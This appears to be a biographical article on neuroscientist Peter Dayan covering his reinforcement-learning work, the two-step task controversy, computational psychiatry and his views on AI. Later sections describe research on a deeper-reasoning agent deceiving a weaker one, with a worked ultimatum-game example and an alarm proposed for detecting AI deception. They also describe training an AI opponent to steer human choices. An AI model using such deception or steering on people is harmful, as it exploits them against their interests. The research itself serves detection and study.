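The variance here measures how uncertain the rat is about its estimate, not how random the reward is. If a rat knows for certain that a lever delivers a reward half the time, its estimate has no variance, even though the rat can't predict the result of each press. Once the model has a value for every available action, it chooses the better ones more often, but not always. Devaluation therefore makes the rat perform an action less often rather than stop altogether.

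Both systems grow more certain with training, but neither becomes completely certain, because the world might change and old experience gradually loses its relevance. This limits the certainty of the stored values more, because they need more experience.

Some made-up numbers show how the rule works for a rat whose pellets were worth 1 and are now worth 0. Suppose planning has 10 units of uncertainty from lack of experience after moderate training and 2 after long training, plus 3 for each step planned. Pressing the lever takes two steps of planning and entering the magazine takes one. Suppose the stored values have an uncertainty of 30 after moderate training, and of 7 for the lever and 6 for the magazine after long training. If the rat has to learn two actions for two foods, it has half as much experience of each, so suppose the uncertainty due to inexperience doubles.

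| Action and training | Uncertainty of planning | Uncertainty of stored value | System that decides | Value used after devaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever, moderate | 10 + 6 = 16 | 30 | planning | 0: presses less |
| Lever, long | 2 + 6 = 8 | 7 | stored value | 1: keeps pressing |
| Magazine, long | 2 + 3 = 5 | 6 | planning | 0: enters less |
| Lever, long, two foods | 4 + 6 = 10 | 14 | planning | 0: presses less |

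The stored value of the lever is still 1 in the second row because the rat has not yet pressed the lever and received a bad pellet. The rat may well know that the pellets now make it ill, but only planning connects that knowledge to the lever. The simulations by Daw and colleagues produced the same four outcomes as the table and the experiments.

On this account, the habit and planning systems pursue the same goal, and habit takes over when it is likely to be more accurate. Economists and psychologists had often described habits as impulses that interfere with a more rational system.

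The model has weaknesses. Daw and colleagues assumed that each step of planning adds error, and they aimed to reproduce the pattern of the results, not the exact rates of pressing. The model also has to finish planning before comparing the two uncertainties, so relying on a habit makes the choice more accurate but saves no computation. As a remedy, they suggested planning a few steps ahead and using stored values for the rest, checking at each stage whether further planning is worth the extra computation.

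Some actions become sensitive to devaluation only if the rat has tasted the food in its devalued state. The standard explanation is that the planning system has to learn the food's new value. Daw and colleagues proposed instead that tasting the food makes planning less uncertain, which allows it to take over from the habit. Unlike the standard explanation, their theory predicts that rats with damage to the habit system should not need to taste the food first.

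### The two-step task and its critics

Experimenters can rarely train people for as long as rats, and they cannot lesion people's brains. Daw, Gershman and colleagues, including Dayan and the neuroscientist Ray Dolan, therefore designed a task that distinguishes the two kinds of control choice by choice, described in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011).

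In this two-step task, a person first chooses between two options, A and B. A usually leads to one state and B to another, but occasionally the destinations swap. The person may then win a reward in the state they reach. If someone picks A, lands by chance in the state that usually follows B, and wins, model-free control makes them more likely to pick A again, because A came before a reward. Planning makes them more likely to pick B, because B leads to that state more reliably.

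People's choices reflected both model-free learning and planning. More surprisingly, brain scans showed that signals in the ventral striatum, which researchers had taken for a purely model-free prediction error, also reflected planning, in about the same proportion as the choices did. This counts against the strict separation between the two in the 2005 model, which Daw, Niv and Dayan had described as a simplification.

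Dayan was among the first to warn about the limits of the two-stage task. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed by simulation that model-free strategies can look like planning under certain conditions. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, pointed out that, conversely, someone who plans with a wrong idea of how the task works can look partly model-free.

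*Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* reports that they came to this by accident. Their participants responded to rewards in a way that neither model-free nor model-based control could explain, and they concluded that the participants had misunderstood the instructions. When they rewrote the instructions as a story with physical causes and effects, the signs of model-free learning almost disappeared.

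In *Model-free decision making resists improved instructions and is enhanced by stimulus-response associations* (2023), Luna, Vadillo and Luque repeated the experiment with more people. The improved instructions encouraged planning, but a direct effect of reward remained, even after the researchers excluded anyone who failed questions about the task. This effect was stronger when the options stayed in fixed positions on the screen, so that people could link each one to a particular movement.

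Dayan replied in a paper with Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and others (2022). They simplified the task and told people almost nothing about it. Each first choice led to its usual destination 80% of the time. In the first of four sessions, 67 healthy volunteers tended from the start to repeat a rewarded choice, whether or not it had led to its usual destination. They seem unlikely to have formed a detailed but mistaken model so quickly. By the third session, after up to 900 trials, only 10 of the 67 showed clear signs of planning.

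The researchers then explained the task to 41 of the people who were still not planning, and 21 of them began to plan, compared with one of 16 who received no explanation. People had learned some of the task's structure without using it to make choices. Even in the first session, they took about 400 milliseconds to press the next key after a usual transition and 514 after a rare one.

The reply shows that people can behave in a model-free way when a task is unfamiliar, but not that they did so in the original version, where they had received instructions. Castro-Rodrigues and Akam conceded that their results bear on that question "only indirectly". Their volunteers also moved towards planning with practice, whereas rats move away from it. The paper's explanation is that the task was harder to model at first and that its rewards kept changing, which stopped the stored values from settling.

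The criticism has therefore weakened the two-step task as a measure of how much a person relies on habit. It has weakened the distinction between habit and planning much less, because that distinction rests on devaluation and lesion experiments in animals. Researchers are still studying how people switch between the two. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) used a version of the task to test whether people can learn to plan more when their surroundings require it.

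### The DeepMind connection

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is the unit's best-known alumnus and spoke at its 21st-birthday event in 2019. By the usual account, he met Shane Legg at the unit when both were postdoctoral researchers, and the two founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman. Dayan was the unit's director at the time.

Looser accounts claim, on weak evidence, that DeepMind began at the Gatsby Unit or that Dayan influenced its direction. The Gatsby Charitable Foundation describes Hassabis only as an alumnus, though it would have every reason to advertise a closer link. An old version of Dayan's Wikipedia entry lists Hassabis among the people Dayan influenced, but an infobox entry is poor evidence of who shaped a company.

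The firmest link is technical. DeepMind's Atari program used Q-learning, and Dayan had helped to prove that the basic form of Q-learning converges. The link does not extend to AlphaFold2, the protein program behind Hassabis's Nobel Prize, which learned from known protein structures, not from rewards. *Hopfield, Hinton, and Hassabis* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2024) mistakenly attributes AlphaFold2 to deep Q-learning.

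### Prizes and the Royal Society

In 2012 Dayan received the Rumelhart Prize, worth $100,000, which the Cognitive Science Society awards for contributions to the theoretical foundations of human cognition. David Rumelhart had co-written the book that drew Dayan into the field. The citation covers reinforcement learning and dopamine, but also less well-known work. Dayan had argued that a population of neurons can represent a range of possibilities and their probabilities instead of a single best guess. He had also studied the hippocampus, a brain region essential for memory, which replays patterns of activity during sleep. He suggested that this replay keeps old memories readable while the cortex changes how it encodes information.

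In 2017, Dayan shared the €1 million Brain Prize, awarded by Denmark's Lundbeck Foundation, with Dolan and Schultz for work on how the brain detects rewards and uses them to guide behaviour. The dopamine theory was central to Dayan's contribution. By then, Dolan was also a close colleague: he directed the Max Planck UCL Centre, and Dayan was his deputy. Kelland (2017) reports in *Work on brain's reward system wins scientists a million euro reward* that the two opened a bottle of champagne in London when they heard the news.

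The Royal Society elected Dayan a fellow in 2018. Its profile of him emphasises the many mechanisms by which people and other animals seek reward and avoid punishment, and their resemblance to algorithms from artificial intelligence. That description fits his work on habit and planning at least as well as his earlier work on dopamine.

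## Tübingen since 2018: disordered decisions and views on AI

Dayan spent 2017–2018 on leave at Uber AI Labs. Academia Europaea lists the leave but gives no details of the work. In 2018 he moved to Tübingen in southern Germany to become a director of the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics.

The Max Planck Society recruited Dayan and Li Zhaoping as a "husband and wife team", according to its *Peter Dayan and Li Zhaoping appointed to the Max Planck Institute*. Li, who had also helped to start the Gatsby Unit, became a professor at the University of Tübingen and a Max Planck Fellow at the institute. She studies vision and smell, and has proposed that the primary visual cortex creates a map of the visual field that guides attention.

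The institute grew out of a cybernetics research group started in 1958. Dayan told Tübingen Research Campus that it was one of the main places where theoretical neuroscience began, and that the chance to shape its next phase was critical to the decision to move. He was to set up a department of computational neuroscience and help reorient the whole institute, a change he described to Cyber Valley as a move from its second generation to its third.

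Much of that work has been recruitment, which is continuing. Ivan de Araujo, who studies how the brain and the digestive tract interact, became a director in May 2023, according to the Max Planck Society. In July 2025 Dayan's *Max Planck Group Leader positions at Biological Cybernetics* (2025) invited applications from prospective group leaders. Two months later the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *Director (f/m/d)* (2025) advertised for another director, in human cognition. As of 2026, the Max Planck Society's *Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics* still describes the institute as in a phase of "reorientation and expansion".

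As of autumn 2026, the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics names Dayan and de Araujo as its directors. Some profiles also call Dayan the managing director, the person who represents the institute. He held that post in 2020, and the German science news service idw quoted him under the same title in November 2023. But the post normally changes hands every three years, according to the institute's *Organizational Structure*, so these profiles don't reliably show who holds it now.

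Dayan also has a chair in computer science at the University of Tübingen, which came with an Alexander von Humboldt Professorship. The award is Germany's richest research prize, worth five million euros over five years, according to the university's *New Humboldt Professor is a perfect fit with Tübingen research* (2019). It goes to researchers who have made their names abroad and agree to work in Germany for at least five years. Dayan took it up in January 2020, just before the pandemic, and told Cyber Valley that it was very hard to recruit people he couldn't meet. Meanwhile, he worked with university colleagues on a programme to take students from a bachelor's degree to a PhD, which is unusual in Germany. In 2023 he became a member of the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences.

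### From good decisions to bad ones

Dayan's department works on neuromodulators, reinforcement learning in the brain, and computational psychiatry, the study of mental disorders as failures of computations such as prediction and choice. He told Cyber Valley that after about 20 years of studying good decisions, it seemed time to ask what happens when people, other animals and machines make bad ones. Colleagues in London were already studying neurological and psychiatric disease. He had become deputy director of the Max Planck UCL Centre for Computational Psychiatry and Ageing Research there, and its website still listed him in that post in August 2022.

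He also had a medical reason. In the Humboldt Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence for Psychiatry* (2021), Dayan pointed out that psychiatry lacks biomarkers, measurable signs that would settle a diagnosis, indicate the right treatment and predict how an illness will develop. He hopes models of decision-making can supply "alternative or additional coordinates" for describing what has gone wrong. He studies disorders including depression, anxiety, obsessive-compulsive disorder, addiction and borderline personality disorder.

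A made-up example shows what such a coordinate might be. Two people take up a new activity that is rewarding every time, though neither expects a reward at first. Both learn its value from prediction errors. One feels a reward of 1 as only 0.4 but learns quickly, with a learning rate of 0.5. The other feels the full reward but learns slowly, with a learning rate of 0.2.

| Rewards so far | Value for the person with weak feelings | Value for the slow learner |
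|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.89 |

After one reward the two people are identical, and would give a doctor the same answer about how much they looked forward to the activity. But persevering will help the slow learner a lot and the other person hardly at all. A researcher could in principle tell them apart by fitting the learning rule to a long series of their choices, and choose a treatment accordingly.

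In practice this is harder, because researchers see choices and not values. Someone who feels rewards weakly may make the same choices as someone who feels them fully but chooses more erratically, so researchers need a task that separates the two in some other way. They might also mistake a patient's confusion about the instructions for a symptom, a risk raised by the dispute over the two-step task.

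Dayan's group tests its models mostly with tasks that people do online. It also uses brain scans, drugs that act on neuromodulators and, with collaborators, measurements from patients' brains during surgery. In his summary of the department's work, Dayan says the experiments are meant to refute and refine models, not just illustrate them.

When the Humboldt Foundation asked Dayan to imagine the future of psychiatry, he expected doctors to have much more detailed data on how patients move around and deal with other people. A psychiatrist might then notice sooner that an illness was returning and choose a more personal treatment, perhaps one partly delivered by AI. He hoped that the "essential connection between patient and psychiatrist" would remain. He did not mention privacy, an obvious concern with such data. He also told Cyber Valley that not everything in psychiatry comes down to unfortunate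 decisions, "but we are starting there".

### Deception between unequal minds

Many human decisions depend on what other people are thinking, and the group's work on such decisions bears on both psychiatry and AI. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), with Dayan as senior author, studied how one agent can deceive another that reasons less deeply, and what the victim can do about it.

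They describe agents by their depth of mentalising, which is the number of layers of "I think that you think" in their reasoning. An agent at level −1 only reacts to what others do. An agent at level 0 assumes that others merely react, and infers from their actions what kind of agents they are. An agent at level 1 assumes that others are at level 0, so it can predict what they will conclude from its behaviour and act to mislead them. An agent can model only agents at lower levels. A more sophisticated opponent would have a full model of the agent, so trying to model that opponent would lead to paradoxes of self-reference.

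One of their test cases is the repeated ultimatum game. In each round a sender proposes how to divide some money, and a receiver accepts or refuses. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the deception works.

Suppose there are fifteen rounds with ten coins each, and the sender begins by offering one coin. The receiver, at level 0, can imagine only two types of sender and considers them equally likely. A stubborn sender never improves the offer. A responsive sender has an even chance, after each refusal, of raising it to four coins for the rest of the game. Refusing therefore costs the receiver one coin now but might bring three extra coins in every later round:

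expected gain from refusing = chance that the sender is responsive × ½ × 3 × rounds left

| Round | Chance that the sender is responsive | Expected gain from refusing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10.5 | refuse |
| 2 | 33% | 6.5 | refuse |
| 3 | 20% | 3.6 | refuse |
| 4 | 11% | 1.8 | refuse |
| 5 | 6% | 0.9 | accept |

Each time the receiver refuses an offer and the next one is no better, it becomes more convinced that the sender is stubborn. It gives up in round 5 and accepts one coin in each of the last eleven rounds. A level 1 sender can foresee this, so it holds out and earns 99 coins, whereas giving way after the first refusal would have earned it 84. The receiver ends up with 11 coins instead of 56. It applies Bayes' rule correctly throughout, but its model of the sender doesn't include the possibility that the sender is holding out because of what the receiver will infer.

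Alon and colleagues give the weaker agent, the receiver, an alarm. The receiver can use Bayes' rule to find which of the sender types it knows best fits the evidence, but even that type may fit badly. The alarm checks for this by comparing the behaviour the receiver sees with what it would expect. Suppose that senders of both types would add an extra coin in one round out of three, at random. Eight offers in a row of just one coin would then have a probability of only about 4% for either type. The receiver can detect that something is wrong even though it still can't tell what the sender is doing.

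It then stops relying on its beliefs and switches to a defensive policy. If the receiver refuses every offer after the eighth, it gives up seven coins, but the sender earns only 36 in total. A sender who expects this does better by giving way at the start and taking the 84. The threat works because the receiver is willing to act against its own immediate interest.

Alon and colleagues simulated the mechanism in the ultimatum game and in a zero-sum game where only one player knows which of two sets of payoffs applies. The alarm made the outcomes more equal and reduced exploitation by the more sophisticated agents. They acknowledge that a still more sophisticated opponent can take the alarm into account, but argue that doing so leaves it less room to exploit the victim. How much less depends on the game, and in the example, a sender who imitated the expected variation by adding a coin now and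 then would still earn about 95.

The paper offers psychiatry a possible account of suspicious or conspiratorial thinking. Someone whose alarm goes off too easily would see deception everywhere, even without an elaborate theory of what other people were plotting. Alon and colleagues also suggest using the mechanism as a blueprint for systems that detect when AI agents deceive people or each other, and they list AI safety among the paper's implications. The simulations support these ideas only indirectly, because they included neither patients nor present-day AI systems.

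### Steering and predicting people

Dayan had already worked on manipulating real people. In 2020 he, Amir Dezfouli and Richard Nock described a way of training an artificial opponent to influence human choices. They first trained a neural network to imitate people's choices in a task. They then used reinforcement learning to train the opponent against this network, and finally had the opponent play against people.

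In one task, people repeatedly chose between two options, and the opponent decided on which trials each option would be rewarded. It had to assign both options the same number of rewards, so it could not steer people towards one by rewarding it more often. It learned to place the other option's rewards on trials when the person was unlikely to choose that option, and people picked the target option about 70% of the time. The method also worked in a task that required people to hold back a response and in a game of investing money with a partner.

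An opponent of this kind has to be trained against a good model of human behaviour. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) introduced a much more general model, Centaur. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz led the project, and Dayan was one of many co-authors. They argued that most models are too narrow to explain the mind as a whole. For example, AlphaGo does little besides play Go, and prospect theory, an influential account of how people make choices, doesn't explain how they learn or plan.

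The researchers built Centaur by further training a large language model on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which contained more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people. Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of the training data more accurately than existing psychological models did, and it also generalized to tasks with a new story or structure.

Dayan's earlier models used quantities, such as prediction errors and learning rates, that researchers can look for in the brain or compare between a patient and a healthy person. Centaur predicts more behaviour than those models, but its predictions come from the billions of connections of a language model. Researchers still have to work out what the network has learned before they can use it to explain why people choose as they do.

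### Public statements on AI

Dayan discussed AI most directly in two interviews from the start of his time in Tübingen. One, with Cyber Valley, is undated, but Cyber Valley gave his age as 54, so it took place before his birthday in August 2020. Asked in that interview what AI is, he said that it aims to give machines two rather different kinds of ability. The first is using past information and skills to solve problems flexibly in new situations. The second is doing things that people find easy as long as they don't think about them too hard, such as running over rough ground.

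He expected AI to go well beyond people in the first of these, because "there's no obvious sense in which humans are the pinnacle of intelligence". He compared this with arithmetic, where nobody thinks humans are the best possible calculators. Asked where AI could bring big changes to everyday life, he named self-driving cars, but said he was answering as a regular person rather than a professional.

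In the second interview, which the Humboldt Foundation last updated on 9 April 2021, the interviewer said that some people expect AI to improve lives massively while others fear that it could spin out of control and threaten humanity, and asked which side was right. "As ever, both are right," Dayan answered. He said that AI is a set of powerful technologies that people can use for good or bad, and that it can have unforeseen consequences of both kinds. He added that it was already revolutionising people's lives, but that its longer-term effect was very hard to predict.

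He added that models for recognising images and generating language had "only rather recently crossed the threshold of being unembarrassing", so there was "a very long way to go". He said this a year and a half before ChatGPT was released, and AI has since made much of that progress. Binz, who now leads a group at Dayan's Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, said in the institute's November 2026 interview *An AI Agent Never Gets Bored* that he hardly writes code himself any more and that one researcher can do work that used to require a whole team.

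The Humboldt Foundation also asked Dayan whether AI could ever be truly creative. He cited the saying that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, and suggested that randomness might replace the inspiration. His example was AlphaGo. Human experts admired some of its unusual moves as if they came from a future century of play. He thought the program's inspiration came largely from random numbers, and its perspiration from the huge amount of computation it applied to them.

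Reinforcement learning depends on trying things out, but nearly all random moves in Go are bad, and AlphaGo's skill lay in recognising the few good ones. The argument is therefore less convincing for fields such as poetry, which have no final score to learn from.

From July 2023 to May 2024 Dayan served on the committee for *Science in the Age of AI*, a Royal Society report on how AI is changing scientific research. The report covers opportunities as well as problems such as irreproducible results and unequal access to data and computing power. Dayan's own views on these points can't be inferred from it, because it is the work of a committee.

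In September 2024 Dayan discussed decision-making, learning and memory on the podcast *Neuroscience and Beyond*. He was also a keynote speaker at *Braitenberg 100*, a symposium on computational neuroscience held by the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in the summer of 2026.

In the interviews of 2020 and 2021, Dayan took no position on how to regulate AI or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. He also did not say how likely AI is to cause human extinction. He answered "Both are right" to a question that mentioned the fear that AI threatens humanity, but his explanation dealt only with good and bad uses and unforeseen effects, so he was not necessarily agreeing with that fear.
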